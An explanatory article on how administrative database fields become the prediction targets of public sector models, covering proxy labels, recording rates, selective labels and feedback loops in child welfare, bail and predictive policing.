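# How administrative record categories become the objectives of public sector models

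## From a database field to a model's goal

Public agencies keep records because their work requires them. A police officer logs an arrest, a benefits office notes an overpayment, and a clinic marks an appointment as missed. Many agencies now also train statistical models on these records, and staff consult the predictions when deciding whom to investigate, audit or support. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from criminal justice, child abuse prevention, tax audits and services for job seekers. Each model is trained to predict a particular outcome, usually a column already in the agency's database. The column an analyst picks becomes the model's objective, even if the people who designed that column were thinking only of billing or a court deadline.

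An administrative record is data that an agency creates while doing its work, rather than to measure something for research. A field is one column of such a record, for instance "arrested" or "date case closed". The schema is the design of the whole database: its fields, the values each may take, and how its tables connect. Many fields have a code list, the fixed set of values that staff may enter.

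Three more terms are easily confused: intended outcome, proxy and target variable. If a teacher wants pupils to read at home, reading at home is the intended outcome, and nobody records it directly. The school sends home a log for parents to sign, and the signature is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. If the school later trains a model to flag pupils who don't read enough, the analyst might use the spreadsheet column "log signed by Friday" as the target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. That column would have a "no" for a girl who reads every night but whose father works late and doesn't sign, and a "yes" for a boy whose mother signs without checking. A model that fits the column perfectly will therefore predict which parents sign the log on time. The gap between reading and signing is systematic, because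 some families are more likely than others to have a parent working late, and such a gap is called target variable bias.

### One record, from event to action

Suppose a woman in a Midwestern American state thinks that the couple next door neglect their child. Whatever is happening in that house is the event, and no record of it exists yet. She first has to choose whether to call the child welfare hotline. If she doesn't call, the recording rate, the share of true cases that end up in the record, drops slightly. This rate can differ between groups and places because some families are seen by more people who might call. The encyclopedia article *Crime Rates* notes that an assault is similarly recorded only if someone reports it and the police then conclude that a crime occurred.

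*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens in one such state if she calls. A worker at the state department decides whether the evidence substantiates the allegation. If it does, the case goes to a contracted agency, whose caseworkers assess the family and make recommendations to the court. After a period of parenting classes and other help, the caseworkers recommend to the judge and the district attorney's office that the child go home or be placed in foster care, with relatives or with an adoptive family.

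That outcome becomes a coded entry, using codes chosen by people who never met the family. The pressure behind their choices often comes from outside the agency. *When data drive health* (Koopman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) traces much of what clinics record to health insurers' demands for information. In the Midwestern agency, state rules require caseworkers to complete risk questionnaires when a family arrives and again when it leaves, but some scores are still missing. Moon and colleagues found that a missing score could mean that the parents had refused, that they were in hospital or jail, or that the caseworker thought the family needed too little help to make the questionnaire worthwhile. The database doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

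An analyst then makes the data extract by copying selected rows and columns out of the working database, and decides which years to include and what to do with incomplete cases. This step can remove many records. Moon and colleagues had discharge records for 339 families, but the set with scores from both questionnaires held 133 cases. The extract also reuses data entered for another purpose, as when a caseworker recorded "foster care" to close a file. Scott and colleagues (2017) call this secondary use, and observe that the people who first recorded the data may not know about it.

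The analyst then chooses one column as the label. Moon and colleagues used the discharge outcome, reduced to two values, reunified with the birth parents or not. Other child welfare models use a second referral, or a foster placement within two years, because nobody can directly observe the "risk of future maltreatment" that agencies want to know about. Discharge outcomes are also limited because they exist only for families that the agency took on. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, where the outcome is known only for the people an agency chose to investigate, release or treat.

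Once an engineer has trained the model, it produces a risk score, a number that staff use to rank people, places or cases for attention. Managers decide how high a score must be to warrant attention. A hotline worker taking a call sees the score and decides whether to send an investigator. The investigator's visit creates new records, and if the agency uses them in the next round of training, it creates a feedback loop, in which the model's output changes the data later used to train or judge it. Staff who know that the model uses a field may also start to fill it in differently. This is one cause of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or models optimise it.

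Many people made choices along this path, but most of them were deciding about a child, a form or a file. Only the analyst decided what a model should predict, and had to choose from the records the others had created.

### Why the label states the goal

Most of these models use supervised learning. A model begins as a formula with adjustable numbers. For each past case, a training program feeds some fields into the formula, perhaps the child's age and the number of earlier referrals, and the formula produces a prediction. The program compares the prediction with the label, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the average error across all the cases. It repeats this until the error stops shrinking.

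The label column is the only part of the training procedure that marks an answer as right or wrong. The statute that set up the agency doesn't affect the calculation, and neither does a caseworker's private view that a family was doing fine, unless somebody has turned it into a column. Whoever chooses the label column therefore sets the model's goal.

"Goal" is shorthand, since a trained model doesn't want anything. The label is also only part of the specification, because the engineer chooses how heavily to count each kind of mistake. Overall accuracy can be misleading. Among the models that Moon and colleagues built from questionnaire scores alone, the best was right about 86.4% of the time but identified only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not go home. An engineer can correct some of that by giving the rarer outcome more weight, but reweighting doesn't change what the database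 column records.

A legislator would have trouble finding the goal of such a model. The law and the policy paper will contain words like "safety" and "risk", but the working definition sits in an extraction script, the short program that copies the data out, or in a data dictionary, the document that lists each field and the meaning of its codes. A single line of script might assign a 1 to every child with a placement date within 730 days of the first call, and a 0 to everyone else. People have to choose the two-year window and which placement codes count, including whether a fortnight at a grandmother's house does. The 0s include children whose families moved to another state, so a missing record is treated as evidence of safety. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that the exact choice of prediction target is often a policy choice, and that developers should not be solely responsible for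 it. These choices can still feel like tidying up data to the person writing the script.

### How available data shapes the question

Translating a real-world aim into a prediction task is called problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that cares about "creditworthiness" and ends up predicting whether a borrower will miss a payment. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives an unusually close view of this process in practice. It follows a project at a private company, called CarCorp in the paper, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist for six months. CarCorp sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a loan. The trade calls these people "leads", and a manager wanted better ones.

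The business team defined a good lead as one that the dealer can finance. Dealers have different rules, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, and the data scientists said they could not build that model. Credit scores weigh heavily in such decisions, and CarCorp had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads. The common view in the market was that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies, in which the score stands in for the dealer's decision, the decision for whether the lead can be financed, and that for the lead's quality.

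Many of the scores came as ranges, and the range from 476 to 525 straddled the threshold. At best the models did slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure by describing how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, but did not mention the difficulty of defining a good lead, which was the problem the project had started with.

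The two versions of the task would also have treated people differently. Matching gives most applicants some chance of reaching a dealer, but it repeats whatever prejudices shaped the dealers' past decisions. The threshold might reduce the influence of those prejudices, but it shuts out everyone below 500. Passi and Barocas do not think either is clearly fairer. They argue that nobody on the project debated the choice in terms of fairness because the available data and the cost of buying more had settled it.

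This evidence comes from one stalled project in one company, though the researchers report similar dynamics in other projects there. The dynamics are probably stronger in government, if Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues are right that companies can often fall back on return on investment, while agencies deal in health, welfare and education, which are harder to quantify. Pine and colleagues (2016) found a similar preference for convenient data in healthcare, where developers of measures could not get at the richer data in medical records and turned to sources that were already somewhat standardised and easier to extract.

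Convenient database fields tend to record how an institution responded to a problem rather than the problem itself. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of using admission to intensive care as a proxy for the severity of a COVID-19 case, when admission also depends on whether a bed is free. Some proxies are much better. Their review also describes a proposal to predict which patients will die within a year, so that surgeons can avoid giving them hip or knee replacements they would not live long enough to benefit from. Death is fairly unambiguous to record and bears directly on this decision. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suspect that such clear cases are uncommon.

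Ordinary testing will not reveal which sort of proxy an agency has. Analysts usually test a model on records held back from training, which were labeled in the same way as the rest, so a good result shows only that the model predicts the label. If the training and test records are wrong in the same way, Passi and Barocas write, there is "simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". The check has to come from another source. External validation does this by comparing risk scores with an outcome that a different institution recorded.

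### An older argument about official records

Sociologists were arguing about this problem in official statistics long before anyone trained a model on a case file. Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963), in *Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales* (the Spanish text of an essay from the American journal *Social Problems*), started from two complaints by the sociologist Robert Merton about figures on juvenile delinquency. The first was that agencies had not designed their categories for research into its causes. The second was that layers of error lie between what happens and what gets recorded. Kitsuse and Cicourel saw that these are different complaints. More careful counting can reduce the recording errors, but even a complete count would still use categories that weren't designed for studying causes.

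Kitsuse and Cicourel proposed reading the figures as a good measure of agencies rather than a faulty measure of behaviour. Official rates, they wrote, "must be explained in terms of the deviant-processing activities of those organizations" that compile them. They cited early findings from two Californian communities of about 100,000 people each. The first was slightly larger and had more adult crime, but it had only 3,200 juvenile cases on file, compared with about 8,000 in the second. The first employed two juvenile officers and the second five, so both had about 1,600 cases per officer. Two towns are weak evidence, and a town with more juvenile crime may hire more officers because of it. Still, a model trained to predict juvenile records from these files would learn a good deal about how many juvenile officers each town employed.

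A child protection agency exists to prevent harm, including harm it never records, so it cannot fully accept Kitsuse and Cicourel's view of official figures. They held that an act no agency had processed was not officially deviant, and so its absence from the figures was not an error.

Record-keeping is hard to improve for research, and Garfinkel explained why in "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Garfinkel and a colleague, Egon Bittner, had wanted to learn from a psychiatric clinic's files who had been treated, for how long and in what way, but the files were full of gaps. Garfinkel's explanation was that the files served another purpose. They were poor accounts of what happened to patients but good enough as evidence that the clinic had met its medical and legal responsibilities, and colleagues who knew how the clinic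 worked could fill in the rest. An analyst working from an extract has the same gaps but no such colleagues to fill them. Heiko Hausendorf, in Bergmann and Meyer's *Ethnomethodologie reloaded* (2021), notes that the chapter reproduces no records, so its case rests on knowledge of the organisation and not on close reading of the files.

Zimmerman (1969), in *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency*, observed caseworkers in a county welfare office. They gave an applicant's claims little weight as evidence until documents supported them. One woman who could not find her citizenship papers offered a slip of paper on which she had once copied her date of birth, and the caseworkers laughed when they heard of it. But they accepted statements that would disqualify an applicant without any proof, reasoning that nobody lies against her own interest. "Eligible" and "ineligible"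 in that office's files therefore rested on different standards of evidence, and a table with one column for the decision would not record the difference.

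## What a model learns when the label is a proxy

Zimmerman's welfare office applied a double standard of evidence, so the mistakes in its files probably ran mostly against applicants. A model trained on those files would learn that bias as part of the pattern. If the mistakes had been random, the model would still have found roughly the right pattern, though a weaker one.

### The recording-rate formula

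Suppose a child welfare agency wants to identify households where adults neglect a child. The variable x stands for everything the model receives about a household, such as its area, the children's ages and any earlier referrals. The true rate, p(x), is the share of households with characteristics x where neglect is happening. The recording rate, s(x), is the share of those households that the agency records as neglect cases. The false-record rate, f(x), is the share of households with characteristics x but no neglect that have a neglect record anyway, for example because a worker believed a neighbour's malicious call.

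A household can come to have a record in two ways. Either neglect is happening and the agency records it, which accounts for a share s(x)p(x) of all such households, or there is no neglect and the agency records it wrongly, which accounts for f(x)(1 − p(x)). The share with a record is the sum:

m(x) = s(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x))

A perfectly trained model outputs m(x), not p(x). For example, a model must give the same prediction, q, to 1,000 households that are identical in the data, 30 of which have a record. With squared error, the average penalty is 0.03(1 − q)² + 0.97q², which is smallest when q is 0.03, the share with a record. Log loss, the other common penalty, is also smallest at 0.03.

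Positive-unlabeled learning is a branch of machine learning for data in which some cases are confirmed positives and the rest could be positive or negative. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the simplest version of the formula, in which there are no false records and the output is the recording rate times the true rate. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives an everyday example of how the recording rate can vary, in which whether a sick person visits a doctor depends on socioeconomic status and on how bad the symptoms are.

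Now take two areas of equal size, again with no false records.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True rate | 10% | 6% |
| True cases | 1,000 | 600 |
| Recording rate | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded cases | 300 | 360 |
| Model's output | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The model wrongly ranks area B above area A, which has 400 more true cases. An agency that sent its investigators to the highest-scoring areas first would begin in area B.

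When area A has the higher true rate and there are no false records, the model wrongly ranks B above A if the ratio of their recording rates, s(B)/s(A), is larger than the ratio of their true rates, p(A)/p(B). Here the recording rate is twice as high in B, while the true rate is only 1.67 times as high in A. If B recorded 45% of its cases, the model would output 2.7% for B and rank the areas correctly, though they would look almost equally risky.

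False records alone can also reverse the order of the two areas, and a few are enough when true cases are rare. Suppose both areas record 30% of true cases, but B also wrongly records neglect in 2% of the households without it. The output for B becomes 0.3 × 6% + 2% × 94%, or about 3.7%, against 3.0% for A. Just over half of the records in B would then be false.

Recording varies from place to place. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe research on flood reports in New York City, where residents of some neighbourhoods reported floods more readily than others, in line with social and economic differences. They also note that a county's recorded disaster losses depend partly on its capacity to collect data on the ground. Arrest records also depend on where the police are.

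More data makes the error more certain. With 1,000 households in each area, the expected counts are 30 for A and 36 for B, and A would come out ahead by chance about one time in five. With 100,000 in each, the expected counts are 3,000 and 3,600, and A would almost never come out ahead.

A simpler model that ignored the area would predict 3.3% for every household. Adding the area makes the model better at predicting records but worse at finding neglect, because it then ranks households in the wrong order. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common advice to train on every available field.

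An analyst who knew the recording rates could divide 3.0% by 0.3 and 3.6% by 0.6 to get the true rates, 10% and 6%. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes this correction and explains why the data alone can't supply the recording rates. An output of 3.0% is consistent with a true rate of 10% if 30% of cases are recorded, 5% if 60% are recorded, or 3% if all are recorded. The records would look the same in each case, so the analyst has to find the recording rate elsewhere or make an assumption about it.

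### When the ranking survives

Some faulty labels still put people in the right order. If s and f are the same for everyone, the formula rearranges to m(x) = f + (s − f)p(x), which is a straight line. As long as s is larger than f, the line slopes upwards, and a higher true rate always gives a higher output. (If s equals f the label carries no information, and if s is smaller the order is upside down.)

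Suppose an agency records 40% of true cases and wrongly records 1% of the rest. Households with true rates of 10%, 6% and 2% would then have recorded rates of 4.9%, 3.3% and 1.8%. The order is unchanged, so an agency with 50 visits to allocate each week could still use the recorded rates to decide whom to visit first. But under a rule such as "investigate every household above 5%", the agency would investigate none of the three, even though two have true rates above 5%.

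*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) proves that if the error rates are constant, training a model to find the best ranking of the faulty labels also trains it to find the best ranking of the true ones. The errors can still make the learned ranking somewhat worse when data are limited.

A model can also rank households correctly by risk when error rates vary between them. Suppose there are no false records, and households at higher risk are more likely to have their cases recorded because they meet more teachers and doctors. Both factors in s(x)p(x) then rise together, so their product preserves the ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that with enough data a model can still learn the right ranking under a broad class of errors that vary from case to case. The ranking can go wrong when recording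 depends on something other than risk, such as district, language or income. The sick person in the survey's example is subject to both kinds of variation, since bad symptoms make a visit to the doctor more likely and poverty may make it less likely.

### Outcomes known only for some people

In these two areas, an unrecorded case counts as a zero, while in other fields the outcome is left blank. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalised the problem using bail, the standard example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

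In a hypothetical court, 100 young defendants have identical files, each showing several missed court dates. The judge releases 20 because a parent has promised in court to drive them to the hearing, and two of those 20 still miss it. Of the 80 whom the judge detains, 40 would have missed theirs if released. The true rate is 42%, but only the 20 released defendants have outcomes, so the model learns a rate of 10%. A court that relied on this figure might release all 100. The files don't record the parents' promises, so further analysis of the files can't reveal the mistake.

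Whether a defendant has a recorded outcome depends on their ability to pay as well as on the judge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set a bail amount, and that defendants who pay it are released. Defendants who can't afford it drop out of the training data.

Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. It arises when researchers judge a diagnostic method only on the patients whom doctors sent for a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies it in models that predict heart attacks and related emergencies, where doctors decide whom to test based partly on clinical information that the model never receives.

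An analyst who drops the blanks runs into the bail problem, and one who fills them with zeros gets the recording-rate formula again, with the testing rate as s(x). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) calls this disparate censorship when the testing rate differs between groups. If 10% of each group is ill, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other without regard to who is ill, a perfect test will produce recorded rates of 8% and 4%, and the group that doctors test less will look healthier.

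Missing labels distort evaluation as well as training. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites research on consumer loans, where the outcome exists only for approved applicants. Differences in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among those applicants than among all applicants. The problem is worse for an agency that borrows a model from elsewhere. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that missing labels can make the link between people's characteristics and the outcome appear to have changed, when the difference is in whose outcomes were observed.

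Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 whom the model scores as riskiest. Comparing failures among the remaining 70 with failures among the strict judge's 70 is fair, provided both judges get similar defendants. The comparison gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, praises newer methods of this kind that Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated in a real criminal justice setting.

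Once an agency starts using a model, the model's threshold can determine which outcomes the agency observes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who publishes a model, scores each person, accepts those above the threshold and observes outcomes only for them. If a lender's first model scores a group of reliable borrowers below the threshold, the lender never lends to them and so gets no evidence of the mistake. If the lender then trains the next model only on accepted borrowers, which the paper calls the naive solution, the training data will not include that group.

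### Decisions that change the outcome

Agencies act to change outcomes, and the label records the outcome after they have acted. Suppose 100 families are in serious difficulty, and in each one a child has a 40% chance of coming to harm if nobody helps. The agency sends every family a support worker, and the rate falls to 10%. Another 100 families, with a rate of 15%, get no visits. A model trained on accurate records of these outcomes predicts a 10% risk for the first group and 15% for the second. If the agency then moves its support workers to the second group, the rate in the first group returns to 40%.

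In child welfare screening, an investigation can lead to services that help the family. Coston and colleagues warn that a model trained without accounting for that help will screen out the families likely to benefit from it.

An agency should choose what to predict based on the decision it is making. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish between interventions and opportunities. For an intervention such as tutoring, an agency wants to know which students would fail without it. For an opportunity such as a loan, a lender wants to know who would repay if they got it. The relevant outcome may never have happened, because the student did get tutoring or the applicant was turned away, so an ordinary model trained on past outcomes doesn't predict either one.

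Sometimes the missing outcome is unknowable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. The paper uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain, and experts' judgments of what would have happened for the others. Those judgments are imperfect, but they concern recovery itself rather than a proxy for it.

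### Goals missing from the label

A label can be recorded perfectly for everyone and still cover only one of an agency's aims. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues called this omitted payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, their 2018 study of bail. Coston and colleagues give the example of hotline workers who want to reduce both immediate danger to a child and the long-term risk of neglect, while the model predicts only one.

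Suppose a child in one family has an 8% chance of serious injury this year and a 5% chance of long-term neglect. In another family the figures are 6% and 40%. A model trained on injuries ranks the first family higher. If the agency considers neglect half as bad as injury, the first family's total is 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 and the second's is 6 + 20 = 26, so the second should come first. Better records of injuries would not change the model's ranking. Somebody has to decide how much neglect counts relative to injury, and people at the same agency may disagree.

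Omitted payoffs also make it hard to compare models with people. A judge who considers a defendant's job and children will sometimes release someone with a fairly high chance of missing court. If the evaluator counts only missed court dates, this judge will look worse than the model. The difference may come partly from bad judgment and partly from the judge's concern for the defendant's family, but the evaluator can't tell how much comes from each using only data on missed court dates.

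### How the faults combine

Guerdan and colleagues use a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows for what influences what, to work out which faults can affect a given label. It contains the fields the model receives, the information only the human decision-maker had, the decision, the intended outcome and the proxy. If the decision can't affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of food, measurement error is the only fault in the diagram. If the decision can affect the outcome, selective labels, intervention effects, selection bias and confounding are also possible. Selection bias arises when past decision-makers treated some kinds of people differently, so that those people are over- or under-represented among the known outcomes. Confounding arises when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, as the parent's promise did in the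 bail example. Guerdan and colleagues discuss omitted payoffs separately.

In practice the faults interact. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), Guerdan, Coston and colleagues use the recording-rate formula but let s and f depend on the decision. They applied it to an algorithm that screened patients for a high-risk care programme and used the cost of medical care as a proxy for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, the cost measure had a false positive rate of 37% and missed 39% of those with real need. Among those in the programme, it had a false positive rate of 64% and missed 13%. This is probably because people in the programme get closer medical supervision, which costs money however ill they are.

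The difference is large enough to matter for individual patients. If two people each have a 20% chance of real need, these error rates give the one outside the programme a 42% chance of a positive result on the cost measure and the one inside it a 69% chance. A model trained on people from both groups would treat the effects of enrolment as illness.

The same paper describes an imaginary patient whose record is wrong whether or not the clinic enrols them in the programme. If the patient isn't enrolled, they have a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. Enrolling them prevents the heart attack, but a doctor diagnoses one by mistake. Anyone comparing the two records would conclude that the programme had caused a heart attack.

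Correcting only for measurement error or only for the effects of treatment may not be enough. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, based on data from randomised trials in healthcare and employment, models that corrected for just one of these remained considerably unreliable. Their method corrects for both, but it assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision, and that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The two areas would break the first assumption, and the parent in court would break the second. Guerdan and colleagues say their method can be combined with other techniques for varying error rates, but those techniques need some knowledge of how the errors vary.

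### What AUC can and cannot measure

Developers often summarise a model's quality with its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case labelled positive a higher score than a randomly chosen case labelled negative, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model whose only input is the area, A or B, would rank B first and get an AUC of 0.52 on the agency's records. If someone could check it against the true cases, its AUC would be 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A model that ranked A first would get 0.48 on the records and 0.57 on the true cases, so an agency that used its records to choose between the two models would pick the worse one.

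In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues, developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. In the two areas, this model would identify all 660 recorded cases. Even with an AUC of 1, it would still miss 940 of the 1,600 true cases.

AUC doesn't reveal the other faults either. The 80 detained defendants have no outcomes, so they don't enter the calculation. Where support workers reduced the harm to children, ranking their families low raises a model's AUC. An aim with no column in the data doesn't affect AUC. Calibration, another common check, compares predicted rates with observed ones. The model for the two areas would pass because 3.0% of the households in A do have a record.

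AUC can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose 5% of households have a true case, and the agency records 40% of those and wrongly records 1% of the others, with neither rate varying between households. A model with an AUC of 0.90 on the true cases would have an AUC of about 0.76 when tested against the records. A manager who saw 0.76 could not tell whether it was due to a poor model or to errors in the records.

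If a model's scores or error rates differ between two groups, the cause could be biased labels or a real difference, so comparing groups doesn't show whether the labels are biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Its suggestions include asking experts, running a dedicated experiment and, under some assumptions, comparing the label with other recorded outcomes.

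Guerdan and colleagues recommend dividing model building into measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, developers decide how to represent the intended outcome using the available fields. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that measure. The usual test on held-back records checks only the prediction step. Developers who skip the measurement step implicitly assume that the proxy and the intended outcome are the same. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgment that rely on this assumption.

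## Arrests and recorded crime in predictive policing

Predictive policing means using statistical forecasts to decide where officers should patrol or which people they should watch. Police want to predict crime, but no database contains every crime. Police databases hold narrower kinds of record, and arguments about predictive policing are often mistaken because people confuse one kind with another.

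### Three kinds of police record

A reported incident starts when somebody contacts the police, for example a shopkeeper whose back door has been forced. A discovered incident is one that officers come across themselves, for example when they patrol a park and see a man smoking cannabis. Either kind can lead to an arrest, in which officers take a person into custody, but many incidents never do.

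Around 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Drug possession is different because neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to call the police. The same paper describes research in Kensington, where police tended to accept middle-class complaints and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

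The best-known American systems relied on different records:

| System | What it forecast | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| PredPol, in its Los Angeles trial | Burglary, car theft and theft from cars | Crimes reported to the police |
| HunchLab | Property and violent crime | Victims' reports |
| Pittsburgh's hot-spot programme | Serious violent crime | Recorded incidents and emergency calls |
| Chicago's "heat list" | Who would shoot someone or be shot | Arrests and locations |
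| COMPAS, used by courts | A new offence within two years | Arrests |

PredPol and Azavea, the company that created HunchLab, both said that they did not use arrests (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, 2021). The researchers in Pittsburgh went further by choosing offences that people were likely to report whether or not police were nearby (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020).

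### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), an influential early study, compared police records of drug crime, which depend heavily on police activity, with an estimate of actual drug use in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac estimated how many people in each grid square used illegal drugs by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but in the 2010 police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland.

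Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Police who followed it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

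Their article calls the records arrests, but Lum later explained in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest or citation. Leaving out arrests would therefore not have solved the problem, because arrests and crime reports both depend on where officers look for drugs.

Some critics objected that people may use drugs away from home. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in private homes or at parties and clubs, and that roughly 65% of the incidents were possession offenses. The estimate is weaker for the other incidents, since people are less likely to sell drugs near where they live.

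PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. This is a fair reply, and it means that Lum and Isaac tested the algorithm on records that PredPol did not use. But the company was also agreeing with their main point, that the same program can be reasonable with one data field and discriminatory with another.

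### How patrols can create their own evidence

Lum and Isaac also simulated a feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they added 20% to the crimes observed there and fed the new total back into the algorithm. The gap between predictions for flagged squares and lower predictions for the rest kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, but *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically how such a loop can escalate.

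The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gets another ball of that colour. Crime in the other area adds no ball, because the officer wasn't there to discover it.

Suppose the two areas have identical crime, the officer discovers one crime on every patrol, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Here is one way the first days could go:

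| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of patrolling A | Officer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 and 1 | 80% | ? |

The chance of three patrols in a row in A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four. If a fair coin decided each patrol, it would be one in eight. Over the long run, the split between the areas settles at a random point, with every split equally likely. One city in five would end up sending more than 90% of its patrols to one of two identical areas.

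Real police forces start with years of records, so the outcome depends more on history and less on luck. If the urn begins with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, the split will probably stay near 60:40 forever, even though the areas are the same. The loop preserves the old imbalance without making it much bigger.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 52.4% of them. When the urn is evenly split, B gets half the patrols but 52.4% of the new balls. At 60% of the patrols it gets 62.3% of the new balls, and at 90% it gets 90.8%. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it converges to 100%.

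Starting from 100 balls of each colour, it would take trillions of recorded crimes for B to reach 90%. The process is much faster when the areas differ more, or when the system discards old records so that each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn for 1,000 simulated days using the Oakland estimates, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The simulated patrols shifted towards all going to the busier of two regions, which should have received 56.7% of them.

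Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because an area without a patrol can still add to the records. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, and residents report crime accurately, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland region about 60% of patrols. If discovered incidents have a weight of only 6%, the region gets 56.9%, which is almost exactly the correct share. In the urn model, then, runaway feedback is a serious danger for drug crime and a minor one for burglary. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations of PredPol itself, however, the system still seemed susceptible even when the data included many reported incidents.

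The correction filters the crime records without changing the algorithm. Before adding a discovered crime to the urn, the officer draws a second ball and adds the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 go to B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. On average, the patrols discover nine crimes in A and one in B. The rule keeps 10% of A's crimes and 90% of B's, an average of 0.9 from each area, so both areas add equally to the urn. With this rule, the simulated urns settled near the correct shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them with a lot of noise.

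A police force can use the correction only if its records have a field that distinguishes incidents officers discovered from those residents reported. The correction adjusts only for where patrols went. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and warn that the correction might not work otherwise.

The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Akpinar and colleagues recount that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones during the Pittsburgh experiment, and that officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Patrols like these add almost nothing to the arrest records. If they prevent crimes that victims would have reported, crime records understate how much crime the area would have without patrols, and police using the next forecast may send too few officers there.

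### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

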